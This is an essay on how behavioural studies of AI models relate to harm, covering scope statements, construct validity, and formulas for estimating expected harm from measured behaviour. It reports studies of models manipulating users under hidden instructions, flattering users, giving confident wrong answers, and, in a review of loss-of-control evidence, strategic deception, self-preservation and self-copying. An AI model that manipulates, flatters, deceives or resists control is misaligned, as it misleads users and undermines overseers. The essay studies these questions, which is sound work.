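# What behavioural studies of AI can say about harm when they exclude harm and high-stakes domains

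## What does a study leave out when it excludes harm and high-stakes domains?

A behavioural study of AI measures what a model says or does. Researchers send questions to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and count some feature of the answers, such as how often the model agrees with the user, how often it hedges, or which of several options it picks. Designers of a harm evaluation instead want to find out whether, how often or how badly the use of a system hurts people, or would hurt them.

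Researchers often state that their behavioural study is not a harm evaluation. Near the end of the paper, under a heading such as "Limitations" or "Ethical considerations", they list what they did not measure, which topics they did not cover or which uses their results do not support. Such a passage is a scope statement. Many scope statements concern high-stakes domains, such as health, law or money, where a wrong answer can do serious or irreversible damage if somebody acts on it.

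Readers tend to wonder about harm even when a study excludes it. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) posed 142 factual questions to five models, once in full and once with a key detail missing ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Some of the questions came from a test of clinical knowledge, but the study has no data on whether believing an unhedged wrong answer would harm anyone, because two of its authors scored the answers and no user saw them.

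### The answer, the response and the outcome

A researcher can measure at three levels: the model's answer, what the user then believes or does, and the outcome in the user's life. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of people who use language models over long periods, one participant recalls a chatbot's advice to sterilise laboratory frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. The participant evidently did not follow the advice, so there was no outcome to report. The study defines harmful outputs as those that could cause tangible damage "if acted upon", so an answer can count as harmful even if the user ignores it and no damage follows.

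The field's vocabulary makes the levels easy to confuse. "Misleading" suggests an effect on a reader, but researchers often use the word to describe a text. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines the code and explanations that models write for risk prediction. It classifies an explanation as misleading if the explanation describes something other than what the code does. The study does not establish whether any analyst was misled, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

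Measures of a model's behaviour can also disagree with measures of its effect on people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments for the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with a model that had a hidden instruction to push them one way, while a control group read cards with a similar slant. Afterwards everyone rated the belief again and had the chance to act on it, in one task by committing money. The number of manipulative cues in the model's messages did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs and actions changed. Someone who read only the transcripts would have known how often the model tried to manipulate people, but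 could easily have been wrong about how well it worked.

Even this experiment, which was designed to evaluate harm, does not measure harmful outcomes directly. Akbulut and colleagues use a change in belief or behaviour as a proxy, but a changed belief hurts a person only if the change runs against that person's interests. They had to use a proxy because, they write, causing real harm in an experiment is not defensible.

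### Four kinds of exclusion

"We did not evaluate harm" can mean that researchers did not measure harm, avoided a particular domain, did not involve real users, or ruled out a particular use of their results. Often more than one of these is true of the same paper.

*The outcome is not measured.* *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models short written scenarios in which earlier steps had already done something wrong, and recorded which action each model chose next. The scenarios cover high-stakes domains, including healthcare, finance and law, but the models only named an action, and nobody carried it out. The scope statement, headed "Choice, not executed harm", describes the study's harm scores as "upper bounds on counterfactual harm". That description is a little too strong. The rate of unsafe choices may well exceed the rate of actual damage, since an action does no damage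 unless it is carried out. But the scores may not be an upper bound on how severe the damage would be, because Rodríguez Salgado assigned them himself, without a second rater, and a real falsified record could turn out worse than its score.

Research on tone has the same gap. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) systematically reviews studies that compare the empathy of chatbots and clinicians in replies to patients. Chatbots scored about 20 percentage points higher, but the comparison does not measure whether patients' health improved or worsened. The review describes the significance of that lead for patients' health as "uncertain", though it considers the difference large enough to investigate.

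A study can leave out high-stakes domains by restricting what participants talk about. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024) tested whether a chatbot seems more human if its text appears with pauses and visible corrections, as if someone were typing. Participants exchanged up to five messages about hobbies (sport, music, food and films) with each of three versions. Zhou and Hu chose to "gently restrict our conversation topics to everyday scenarios", partly to avoid sensitive material and partly because they had no source of prompts that could deal with a specific customer's question, such as one about a credit card bonus.

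The more recent *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) comes closer to advice that people might act on. It examines how careful models are before they treat one thing as the cause of another. All six of its scenarios concern companies that adopt generative AI, and the paper leaves medicine and finance, where mistakes about cause "may lead directly to harm", as an important open question. This is useful because it explains why the missing domains matter, but it gives no reason to expect models to do better or worse there. The experiment's limits also don't restrict what people ask in practice. Finding out whether real users keep to safe topics requires usage records, such as those published by Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

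*Real users are left out.* In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations where nobody had asked to be persuaded. They simulated 6,000 conversations in which a language model played the user as well as the assistant. The simulated users had 15 styles of reply, from venting to argument, and the topics came from four Reddit forums, one of them about mental health. The team labelled 7,657 assistant turns, and all but three contained at least one technique, most often an appeal to logic.

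That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the techniques it counts include encouragement and citing evidence, which a good doctor also uses. Poungpeth and colleagues note that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades. They simulated the user to make sure they were "not risking psychological harm to real users", but this also meant they could not measure outcomes, since there was no human whose mind could change.

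A study can rule out certain uses of its results. In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) built 36,278 artificial service conversations. In most of them, the assistant goes wrong at a known point by skipping a step, repeating one, or pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers can use the conversations to test detectors that spot the moment of failure. Burdisso and colleagues warn against deploying such detectors in high-stakes settings, such as taking down a patient's details at a clinic, "without domain-specific validation", because missed failures and false alarms have real consequences there. The best detectors in their own tests missed the point of failure by about two turns.

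Studies of confidence include similar warnings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that 30 models stated with the probabilities they computed internally for their answers. On individual questions the two were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.135. The paper ends by cautioning against using stated confidence as the "sole basis for decisions" in high-stakes applications. The study involved no human subjects, but its findings support this warning because a signal that barely tracks the model's own probabilities is a poor guide in any domain.

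Sometimes a paper rules out an interpretation of its score rather than a deployment of the model. *SyPS* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts warrant. Its score measures how much a model's answers shift, in either direction, when the wording of the prompt changes. A model that flatters less under a new wording can therefore score as high as one that flatters more, and the paper rules out using the score as a "standalone measure" of vulnerability to harmful sycophancy. Even tests of high-stakes behaviour carry such warnings. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) presents a test made of high-risk medical questions, but warns that a strong result is not sufficient evidence that a model is safe in clinical practice.

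### Why researchers keep their studies narrow

Some of the reasons for these exclusions are practical and sound, including cost. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) mostly uses models with downloadable weights because commercial models are expensive to test, and it includes one commercial model as a check. Burdisso and colleagues avoided commercial fees by running a downloadable model on their own machines, though generating the conversations still took about 33 days of computing on a graphics processor. Studying people costs more than prompting models, and if injuries are rare, counting them is expensive because it takes many conversations to observe any. If one conversation in 10,000 ended in an injury, a trial of 1,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of recording none.

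Expert judgement is hard to automate. Researchers often process thousands of answers with an autograder, a second language model that scores or classifies text in place of a human rater. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found autograders unreliable at spotting safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance. Autograders did better with overt material such as violence, which is recognisable on its face, whereas bad advice about a pension may read exactly like good advice. They therefore fail in the domains where a team would otherwise need a doctor, a lawyer or an accountant to read every answer. Poungpeth and colleagues used an autograder to label techniques, where they could check its labels against their own. They leave it to domain experts to judge whether a reply to a depressed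 student was appropriate.

Privacy concerns have the same effect. Real conversations about an illness or a debt contain details that people would not want in a public dataset. Burdisso and colleagues could release all their conversations under an open licence because no real person appears in them, but they acknowledge that real users may talk differently.

Exposing people to risk also raises ethical problems, which a bigger budget does not ease. A team that suspects a model of giving dangerous advice about medicines cannot give that advice to patients and wait to see what happens. Zhou and Hu had a further reason for care, although they do not put it this way, because they hid from participants until the end whether their partner was a person or a machine. This can be done to somebody chatting about tennis and explained afterwards, but it would be hard to justify with somebody asking about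 a lump. Because the ethical objection to an experiment grows with the danger, there is likely to be least direct evidence about the most dangerous cases, where a reader would most want it.

A narrow design also has advantages. Sadi and colleagues asked the same question with and without the missing detail, so they could attribute the rise in errors, from 39 to 52 per cent of attempted answers, to its absence rather than to harder questions. Burdisso and colleagues know at which turn each conversation goes wrong because they put the fault there themselves. Logs of real conversations seldom allow either, and a researcher who studied only real injuries would miss a good deal about what models do.

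Academic custom encourages authors to declare the limits that result. *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), from the major machine learning conference NeurIPS, advises reviewers that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for openness about limitations. This does not settle whether declaring a limitation fulfils a researcher's duty. The practical reasons for the missing data are mostly convincing, but they do not indicate how much harm the data would have shown.

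### When the purpose reaches further than the measure

Suppose a team wants to help users get honest advice. It writes 500 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks what the model thinks. In its paper, the team reports that model A agrees with the user 62 per cent of the time and model B 41 per cent, and recommends B as less sycophantic.

Suppose the user was right in 300 of the 500 prompts. Model A may have agreed with all 300 of these users and with ten who were wrong. Model B may have agreed with 205 of the users who were right and told the other 95 that they were mistaken. Both agreement rates are correct, but B gives worse advice. The team set out to help users but measured agreement, which doesn't show how much a model helps, even before considering whether users would have listened. Measurement specialists would call this a problem of construct validity, which is how far a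 measure captures the concept it stands for.

There is nothing wrong with the team's hope. NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist*, which authors fill in when they submit, allows "aspirational goals as motivation" as long as the paper makes clear that it has not attained them. The difficulty is that papers usually state their purpose at the front, in plain and attractive words, and describe the measure in the methods section.

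Zhou and Hu concealed the chatbot's identity in their typing experiment, citing online banking and virtual health advisers as settings where customers may not know what they are talking to. They suggest in the abstract that pauses and corrections improve "perceived naturalness and trustworthiness". Their evidence is ratings and comments from 11 people between 18 and 34, who talked about their hobbies to GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Six of the 11 liked the version with pauses and corrections best, but its ratings were not statistically significantly higher than the plain version's, and trust was not among the eight qualities that participants rated. If the effect did carry over to a health adviser, patients would find the adviser more thoughtful, but its advice would be no better, because all three versions used the same underlying model.

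## Which claims does a measured behaviour support?

Psychologists faced the problem of construct validity long before chatbots existed. A personality test yields a score, but its users want to know about something the score doesn't show directly, such as how anxious a person is. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to specify what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, later explained the reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They thought it naive, in one sense, to ask whether a test is valid. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," they wrote. The same score may support one conclusion but not another.

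Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. To report this correlation, a researcher only needs to describe the students and the conditions. To claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the researcher must also rule out other explanations. If the test measures academic ambition instead, for example, a threat to the students' money should give a different result. In their example, the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The correlation with sweat is the same throughout, but the claim about anxiety needs more evidence than the claim about sweat.

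Sycophancy, like proneness to anxiety, is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from things they can observe. The number of times a model agreed with a user is not a construct, because anyone can count it.

### Writing out each inference

A conclusion about a model usually rests on several inferences, and the intermediate ones are easy to overlook. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) set out a method in which the researcher lists every inference and assumption between the observed performance and the final conclusion or decision, then judges whether each is plausible. Kane considers an interpretation valid if it is clearly stated and supported by appropriate evidence, but not if it is vague or needs a doubtful assumption. In an earlier paper, he applied the method to a test that places students in either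 calculus or remedial algebra, and examined seven assumptions.

The invented team of the previous section, which recommended model B because it agreed with users less often than model A, needs at least five:

1. The scorer recognised agreement correctly.
2. Another 500 prompts of the same kind would give similar rates.
3. The models treat real users much as they treated the prompts.
4. Users are better off with a model that agrees less.
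5. The gain is large enough to outweigh any other differences between A and B.

The fourth assumption fails, since model B told 95 users they were mistaken when they were right. The team could not fix this by adding to its limitations section that it did not evaluate harm, because its recommendation would still depend on that assumption.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, applied this tradition to AI evaluation. They first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot. They then compare what the claim is about with what the researchers measured. The wider the gap between the two, the more evidence the claim needs.

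Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose a model scores well on it. To claim that the model can answer multiple-choice questions of this sort, a developer has to show that GPQA covers the three subjects properly and that the result holds for other sets of questions. To claim that it can answer scientific questions in general, the developer also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results elsewhere, such as in real graduate exams. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. The claim that the model can reason is even harder to support, because a high score might reflect memorised knowledge.

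They distinguish five kinds of validity. The right-hand column below applies each to a study of how often a model agrees with its users.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | In a study of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the test covers the relevant cases | Do the prompts include users who are right, users who are wrong and questions that nobody can settle? |
| Criterion | Whether the score matches or predicts an accepted standard | Do the models that agree most also strike expert readers as the most flattering? |
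| Construct | Whether the test captures the intended concept and nothing else | Does the model defer to users, or are the users simply right? |
| External | Whether the result holds in other settings | Would the rate be the same in a long conversation, or one about a symptom? |
| Consequential | What happens when people interpret and use the score | If companies choose models by this score, do they end up with models that contradict people needlessly? |

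Salaudeen and colleagues argue that researchers should not discard a measurement because it fails to support a broad claim, since it may still support a narrower one. This is a good argument for narrow studies. For example, an agreement rate can show that a new version of a model gives way to users more often than the old one did, even if it provides no evidence about injuries.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by the same group, reduces the method to checking whether what someone tested matches what they claim. The guide is mostly about companies that exaggerate what their models can do, but it notes that the method also applies to claims about risk. Critics who cite an agreement rate as proof of danger therefore have to justify that inference as much as companies that cite it as proof of safety.

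### Do the effects of using a test count?

Specialists disagree about the last row of the table. The best-known case for including effects in validity comes from Samuel Messick. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretations and the actions that people base on a score. If validity covers those actions, their effects bear on it.

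Messick rejected the phrase "consequential validity" because he saw a test's effects as one aspect of construct validity, not as a separate type. He thought a bad effect counts against a test's validity only when it results from a flaw in what the test measures. Suppose a science exam uses needlessly difficult prose, and pupils who know the science but read poorly lose their college places. That counts against the exam, because the low marks partly reflect reading ability, which it was not supposed to measure. It would also count against the exam if the marks were low because it left out an important part of the subject. But if the exam measures knowledge of science accurately and some pupils still lose their places, Messick regarded this as a problem of social policy.

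James Popham, an American scholar of educational testing, argued that including a test's effects in the definition of validity causes confusion. He thought testers should care about what their tests do to people, but should call that concern something other than validity, so that everyone can still discuss whether a score means what it appears to mean. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), went further and made validity a property of the test again. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this condition whatever a hospital does with the reading. The dispute has not been resolved. In 2016, Cizek complained that the field still had no clear and broadly accepted definition of its most fundamental concept.

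Researchers who write "we did not evaluate harm" usually mean harm that a model's answers might do to users. Messick and his critics are arguing about the effects of using a test score. A ranking of chatbots, for example, may do damage by leading a hospital to buy the wrong one, even if the researchers who made the ranking never mentioned patients.

If Borsboom and colleagues are right, a study of agreement can be entirely valid without containing any information about harm, and its scope statement only marks the limits of what it measured. The team must still show that the model has a tendency to defer and that this tendency produces the differences in the score. On Messick's view, harm may count against the study despite the scope statement. Suppose companies adopt model B because of the team's ranking, and B talks users out of correct beliefs. This damage counts against the ranking, even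 though the team made no claim about harm, because it results from the test's failure to measure whether the user was right. But if a company uses an accurate ranking to find the most flattering model because flattery sells, the company is at fault.

In practice the two views differ less than the argument suggests. Borsboom and colleagues' definition also gives grounds to reject the ranking of A and B, since the scores varied with something other than deference. Messick's approach adds a way to find such faults, by looking at what people do with the score. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives a reason to look. It argues that scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, influence decisions far from the setting that produced them. One of its examples is a test of toxic language that became an accepted standard and part of larger test suites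 despite known biases. However, authors can foresee only some of the uses others will make of their work. Messick himself included potential effects "with some trepidation" because they are so hard to forecast.

### Checking claims against designs

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models, and it helps show how often researchers justify treating a score as a measure of a concept. The review began with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Then 29 specialists read the remaining papers, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

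About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a concept without an agreed meaning. About 53 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31 per cent of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

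In this review, Bean and colleagues recorded what each paper reported. A benchmark published without a defence of its validity may still be a good one, but nobody knows until someone checks. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they conclude from the review that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless".

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Some concern the test itself: researchers should choose representative questions, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, explain any reuse of older questions and check whether models met the questions in training. Others concern the interpretation, such as reporting uncertainty, studying the errors and justifying the link between task and concept. The recommendation that matters most for scope statements is to define the phenomenon, because it includes acknowledging "any excluded aspects".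 An exclusion then belongs with the definition, where it limits the meaning of every later number, and not only in a list of regrets near the end. (Whether readers notice it there is a separate question, for a later section.)

The second example concerns a far more serious harm, that developers might become unable to predict or steer an AI system. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to this, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the system's ability to copy itself to other computers. Three raters judged each study's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and fixed rules turned the majority ratings into a verdict. A study with any insufficient rating was "speculative". If most ratings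 were doubtful, the property was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the study's results pointed. If most were reasonable, it was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

The overall verdict was "weakly plausible". No study had high external validity, largely because researchers had tested models in artificial situations. Uuk and colleagues stress that the verdict describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, so the evidence could remain weak however great the danger. They also admit a weakness in their rules, which give the same "speculative" label to a study that found a dangerous behaviour in a somewhat artificial setting and a study that found nothing.

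### One figure, five claims

Suppose a team gives a model 500 prompts that each contain a user's opinion, and finds that the model agrees with the user in 60 per cent of them. People could draw many conclusions from this result. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) offer a useful way to sort them in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, which recommends describing a finding as an observed pattern, a causal effect in a particular setting, or a hypothesis that needs further study, depending on what the study's design supports.

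The claim *"The model agrees with users about 60 per cent of the time"* describes an observed pattern for prompts like those tested. If the team drew the prompts at random from a larger pool, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The claim also needs a check that the scorer recognised agreement, and repeated runs with different wording in case the rate depends on phrasing. But the team tested prompts rather than real conversations, where users may seldom state an opinion, or may state it after 20 messages of argument. Without a sample of actual conversations, the claim about users is a hypothesis.

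*"The model is sycophantic."* As with models A and B, the team needs to know how often the user was right. It also needs a comparison in which the user states no opinion, or the opposite one. If the model takes the same view 58 per cent of the time when nobody has expressed it, the user's opinion accounts for only two points of the 60 per cent agreement rate. If it does so 30 per cent of the time, the opinion accounts for half. With this comparison, the team could report that stating an opinion changes the model's answer in the setting tested. To call the model sycophantic in general, the team would also have to test whether it praises poor work, along with other behaviour that the word covers.

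Data on the model's behaviour alone cannot show that the model makes people surer of mistaken beliefs. Testing that claim requires an experiment that randomly assigns participants to this model or to one that agrees less, and measures their beliefs before and after. Until somebody runs it, the claim is a hypothesis, and Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on manipulation are a reason not to assume it is true. Even a positive result would establish the effect only for similar participants, topics and lengths of conversation.

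*"The model is harmful."* As Li and colleagues point out, advice is often meant to change what people think or do, so anyone who alleges harm has to name an adverse outcome, such as lost money or a delayed visit to the doctor, and examine its relation to the use of AI. The claim also requires a comparison, because the user might otherwise have followed worse advice from a friend, and some idea of how frequent and serious the outcome is. The next section covers the arithmetic for estimating this.

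"Harmful" is also ambiguous. If it means that the model has hurt somebody, one well-documented case is enough to support the claim. If it means that the model does more harm than good, the evidence also has to cover the people it helped.

*"The model is safe"* is the strongest of the five claims, because it covers every way in which the model could hurt someone. A low agreement rate would not establish it, since a model that agreed with users in only 5 per cent of the prompts could still invent the dose of a medicine. The missing evidence includes tests for other hazards, in high-stakes domains, with vulnerable users and over months of use. Li and colleagues warn against concluding from a sample of acceptable answers that a system is safe for sustained use.

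Nobody could supply all of this for a general-purpose chatbot, so a defensible claim of safety can only be that the risk from a stated use is below a stated level. Salaudeen and colleagues advise decision-makers to settle how much risk they will accept before they look at the evidence, and to require stricter evidence where mistakes can do more damage. They would want independent replication before relying on a claim about a model's reasoning in medical triage, but would accept much weaker evidence for a puzzle game. The same study could therefore be enough to approve a model for the game but not for triage.

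### Unmeasured harm and absent harm

A team could truthfully write "we found no evidence of harm" whether it had measured harm carefully and found none or had never measured it, but only in the first case would it be reporting a result. A reader can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the data would have looked different if harm had been common. In the agreement study, the figure would have been 60 per cent however many of the model's users were harmed.

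Li and colleagues describe a four-week study in which Fang and colleagues assigned chatbot users to different kinds of conversation and modes of interaction. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, which is some evidence against a large effect within four weeks. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use. Heavy use may have made people feel worse, or people who already felt worse may have used the chatbot more.

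Even when researchers look for harm and find none, the result may have more than one explanation. Cronbach and Meehl list three interpretations of a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment did not test the prediction properly. Suppose a trial finds that users of a flattering chatbot make no worse decisions than other people. Flattery may be less dangerous than many people think, or the trial may have used a poor measure of decisions or ended before any of them went wrong.

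It is equally mistaken to treat an exclusion as an admission that the model causes harm. Li and colleagues observe that the difficulty of measuring slow, cumulative harms is not evidence that the risk is absent, but it is not evidence of risk either. A team may have left out medical questions because it could not afford doctors to mark the answers, so the omission is not evidence of how the model would have answered. Estimating the harm means starting with the behaviour the team did measure and working out what else would have to happen for the model's answer to lead to an injury.

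## How could a measured behaviour turn into harm, and can its size be estimated?

Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI. A study of a model's answers can supply a starting point for estimating probability and severity, though it measures neither. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends choosing a plausible path from a hazard to a harm, breaking it into measurable steps and assigning a number to each.

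### From a rate of behaviour to an expected harm

For a behaviour such as sycophancy, a first estimate needs five numbers for each domain in which people use the model:

- *share of use*: the fraction of all conversations that belong to the domain
- *rate of the behaviour*: the fraction of those conversations in which the model behaves this way
- *chance of action*: how likely a user who receives such an answer is to act on it
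- *chance of harm*: how likely that action is to hurt somebody
- *severity*: how bad the injury is on average, in a unit such as money or days of illness

The product of the five is the domain's contribution. Adding up the contributions of all domains (the sign Σ below) gives the expected harm per conversation:

Expected harm = Σ (share of use × rate of the behaviour × chance of action × chance of harm × severity)

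Suppose 10 per cent of conversations are about medicines, 5 per cent of those contain a wrong dose, half of the users given a wrong dose take it, and one in 100 of those who take it falls ill for four days. Wrong doses would then cause 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.0001 days of illness per conversation, or 100 days per million conversations.

A behavioural study supplies the rate of the behaviour, and usage records can supply the share of use. The remaining factors depend on what happens after the model answers, which conversations seldom show. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) similarly separates assumptions that researchers can check with conversation data from those that require data on real outcomes. If a study leaves out medicine, the medicine term in the sum is unknown, but it is not zero.

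In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) use a shorter version of the formula, which multiplies failure rate by prevalence and severity. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and argue that current ones report only the failure rate. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Estimates of harm can change a great deal once they include how often a request occurs and how severe its consequences are. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused about 81 per cent of one benchmark's requests for sexual content, 85 per cent of those about violence and extremism, and 98 per cent of those about self-harm. Yu and colleagues multiplied the fraction it did not refuse by how often each subject appears in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They estimated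 that the model would comply with a request for sexual content in about one query in 90, for violent or extremist content in one in 800, and for self-harm content in one in 90,000. Accounting for severity could reverse that order, because an erotic story may hurt nobody while a single answer about self-harm could contribute to a death.

The estimated size of a harm also depends on how many people use the chatbot. Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good answer in 12.5 per cent of cases. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation attributed 59 per cent of use to ChatGPT and 3 per cent to Claude. Such an estimate might help a regulator decide which company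 to visit first, but it depends too much on usage to help a parent decide which chatbot is safer for one child.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment, whereas Rodríguez Salgado described his harm scores as upper bounds. Neither bound is guaranteed. The rate of injury may be lower than the measured rate because many failures injure nobody, but it may also be higher if real users provoke the behaviour far more often than the test prompts do.

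Where data are missing, researchers can ask experts for estimates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed experts which tasks in a hacking benchmark a model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely particular steps of a cyberattack were to succeed. These estimates are still guesses, but making them explicit allows others to dispute them.

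### A worked example: flattering advice about relationships

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) contains enough figures to begin the calculation for a real behaviour. The company classified 37,657 conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. About 12 per cent were about relationships, and an autograder marked 25 per cent of those as sycophantic, compared with 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall. The number of sycophantic conversations about relationships is therefore

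37,657 × 0.12 × 0.25 ≈ 1,130

Because Anthropic rounded the percentages, the count could be anywhere from about 1,060 to 1,200, even if the autograder made no mistakes.

Excluding a domain also changes the overall rate. In these figures, relationships contribute 0.12 × 0.25, or 3 percentage points, to the overall 9 per cent. The other 6 points come from the remaining 88 per cent of conversations. A study that left out relationships would therefore have reported a rate of 6 ÷ 0.88, or about 6.8 per cent, and missed a third of the sycophantic conversations.

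Leaving out a domain can also raise the reported rate. Health made up 27 per cent of the conversations. If none of the health conversations had been sycophantic, a study that excluded them would have reported a rate of about 12 per cent. A reader who knows only that a domain is missing can't tell whether the omission raised or lowered the rate.

The next factor is how likely users are to act on the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which 70.5 per cent of participants who discussed relationships with a chatbot later said they had followed its advice. If Claude's users followed advice at the same rate, and were as likely to follow sycophantic advice as any other, they would have followed sycophantic advice in about 800 conversations (1,130 × 0.705).

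Without the assumption of equal likelihood, which statisticians call independence, the two percentages cannot show how many people acted on flattery. Anthropic's sample contained about 4,520 conversations about relationships. If 70.5 per cent of these users followed the advice, about 1,330 did not. All 1,130 users who received a sycophantic answer could be among those 1,330, in which case nobody acted on one. They could also all be among the followers, so the number who acted on a sycophantic answer could be anywhere from 0 to 1,130.

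The British trial provides only weak evidence on this point. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear relation between a chatbot's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. But in a later exploratory analysis, participants followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them more. That would raise the overlap above 800, but this is only a correlation, and people who prompt more flattery may also be more inclined to take advice.

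Users who act on a sycophantic answer may have done the same without it, because such answers often endorse what the user already meant to do. For example, someone who had decided to leave a partner may have left without being told that the decision was sound. The formula should therefore include only the increase in the chance of acting that the flattery causes. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked.

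The calculation can't go further because neither study measured how likely the actions were to cause harm. If one in ten of the 800 actions hurt somebody, there would be 80 cases, but if one in 1,000 did, there would probably be one or none. Severity is also unknown, and any estimate of it would have to include harm to people who never used the chatbot, such as the partner.

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. Anthropic studied Claude and its users, while the trial studied people in Britain using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with a filter to remove harmful advice. The counts also cover only a sample, not everyone who uses Claude. Still, the arithmetic shows that better data on the chance of harm would help most, because its plausible values differ by a factor of 100 or more. A more accurate sycophancy rate might change the answer by a few per cent.

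Yu and colleagues could complete a similar calculation because they chose a harm that can be measured in money. They estimated what a chatbot's copyright violations might cost a medium-sized platform each year. GPT-4 Turbo failed in 0.6 per cent of a benchmark's attempts to extract copyrighted material. They multiplied this failure rate by the share of queries that try to trick the model (about 1 per cent), the fraction of infringements that end in a claim (about 0.2 per cent), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result was of the order of $10,000 a year.

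The intermediate factors are rough. The 1 per cent covers attempts to trick a model into doing anything at all, and the 0.2 per cent is the number of new American court cases divided by a count of takedown notices. The award is a bigger problem because it is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the largest awards. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which is about 13 times higher if the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, and the liability rises by the same factor. Yu and colleagues present the $10,000 as an illustration and show that it rises steeply for severe cases, but it would mislead a reader who took it as an expected cost.

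### Harm that the formula misses

A conversation can distress a user who never acts on the advice, but the formula counts this as no harm. In the British trial, participants who discussed a personal problem felt worse immediately afterwards than those who chatted about hobbies, although the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. Researchers could account for such distress by adding a separate term to the formula, with the chance and severity of distress in place of the three later factors.

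People can also act on a chatbot's answer by deciding not to do something. For example, a user might cancel a doctor's appointment after the chatbot says a lump is probably harmless. A survey that asks only whether people "did what the chatbot recommended" might not count this case.

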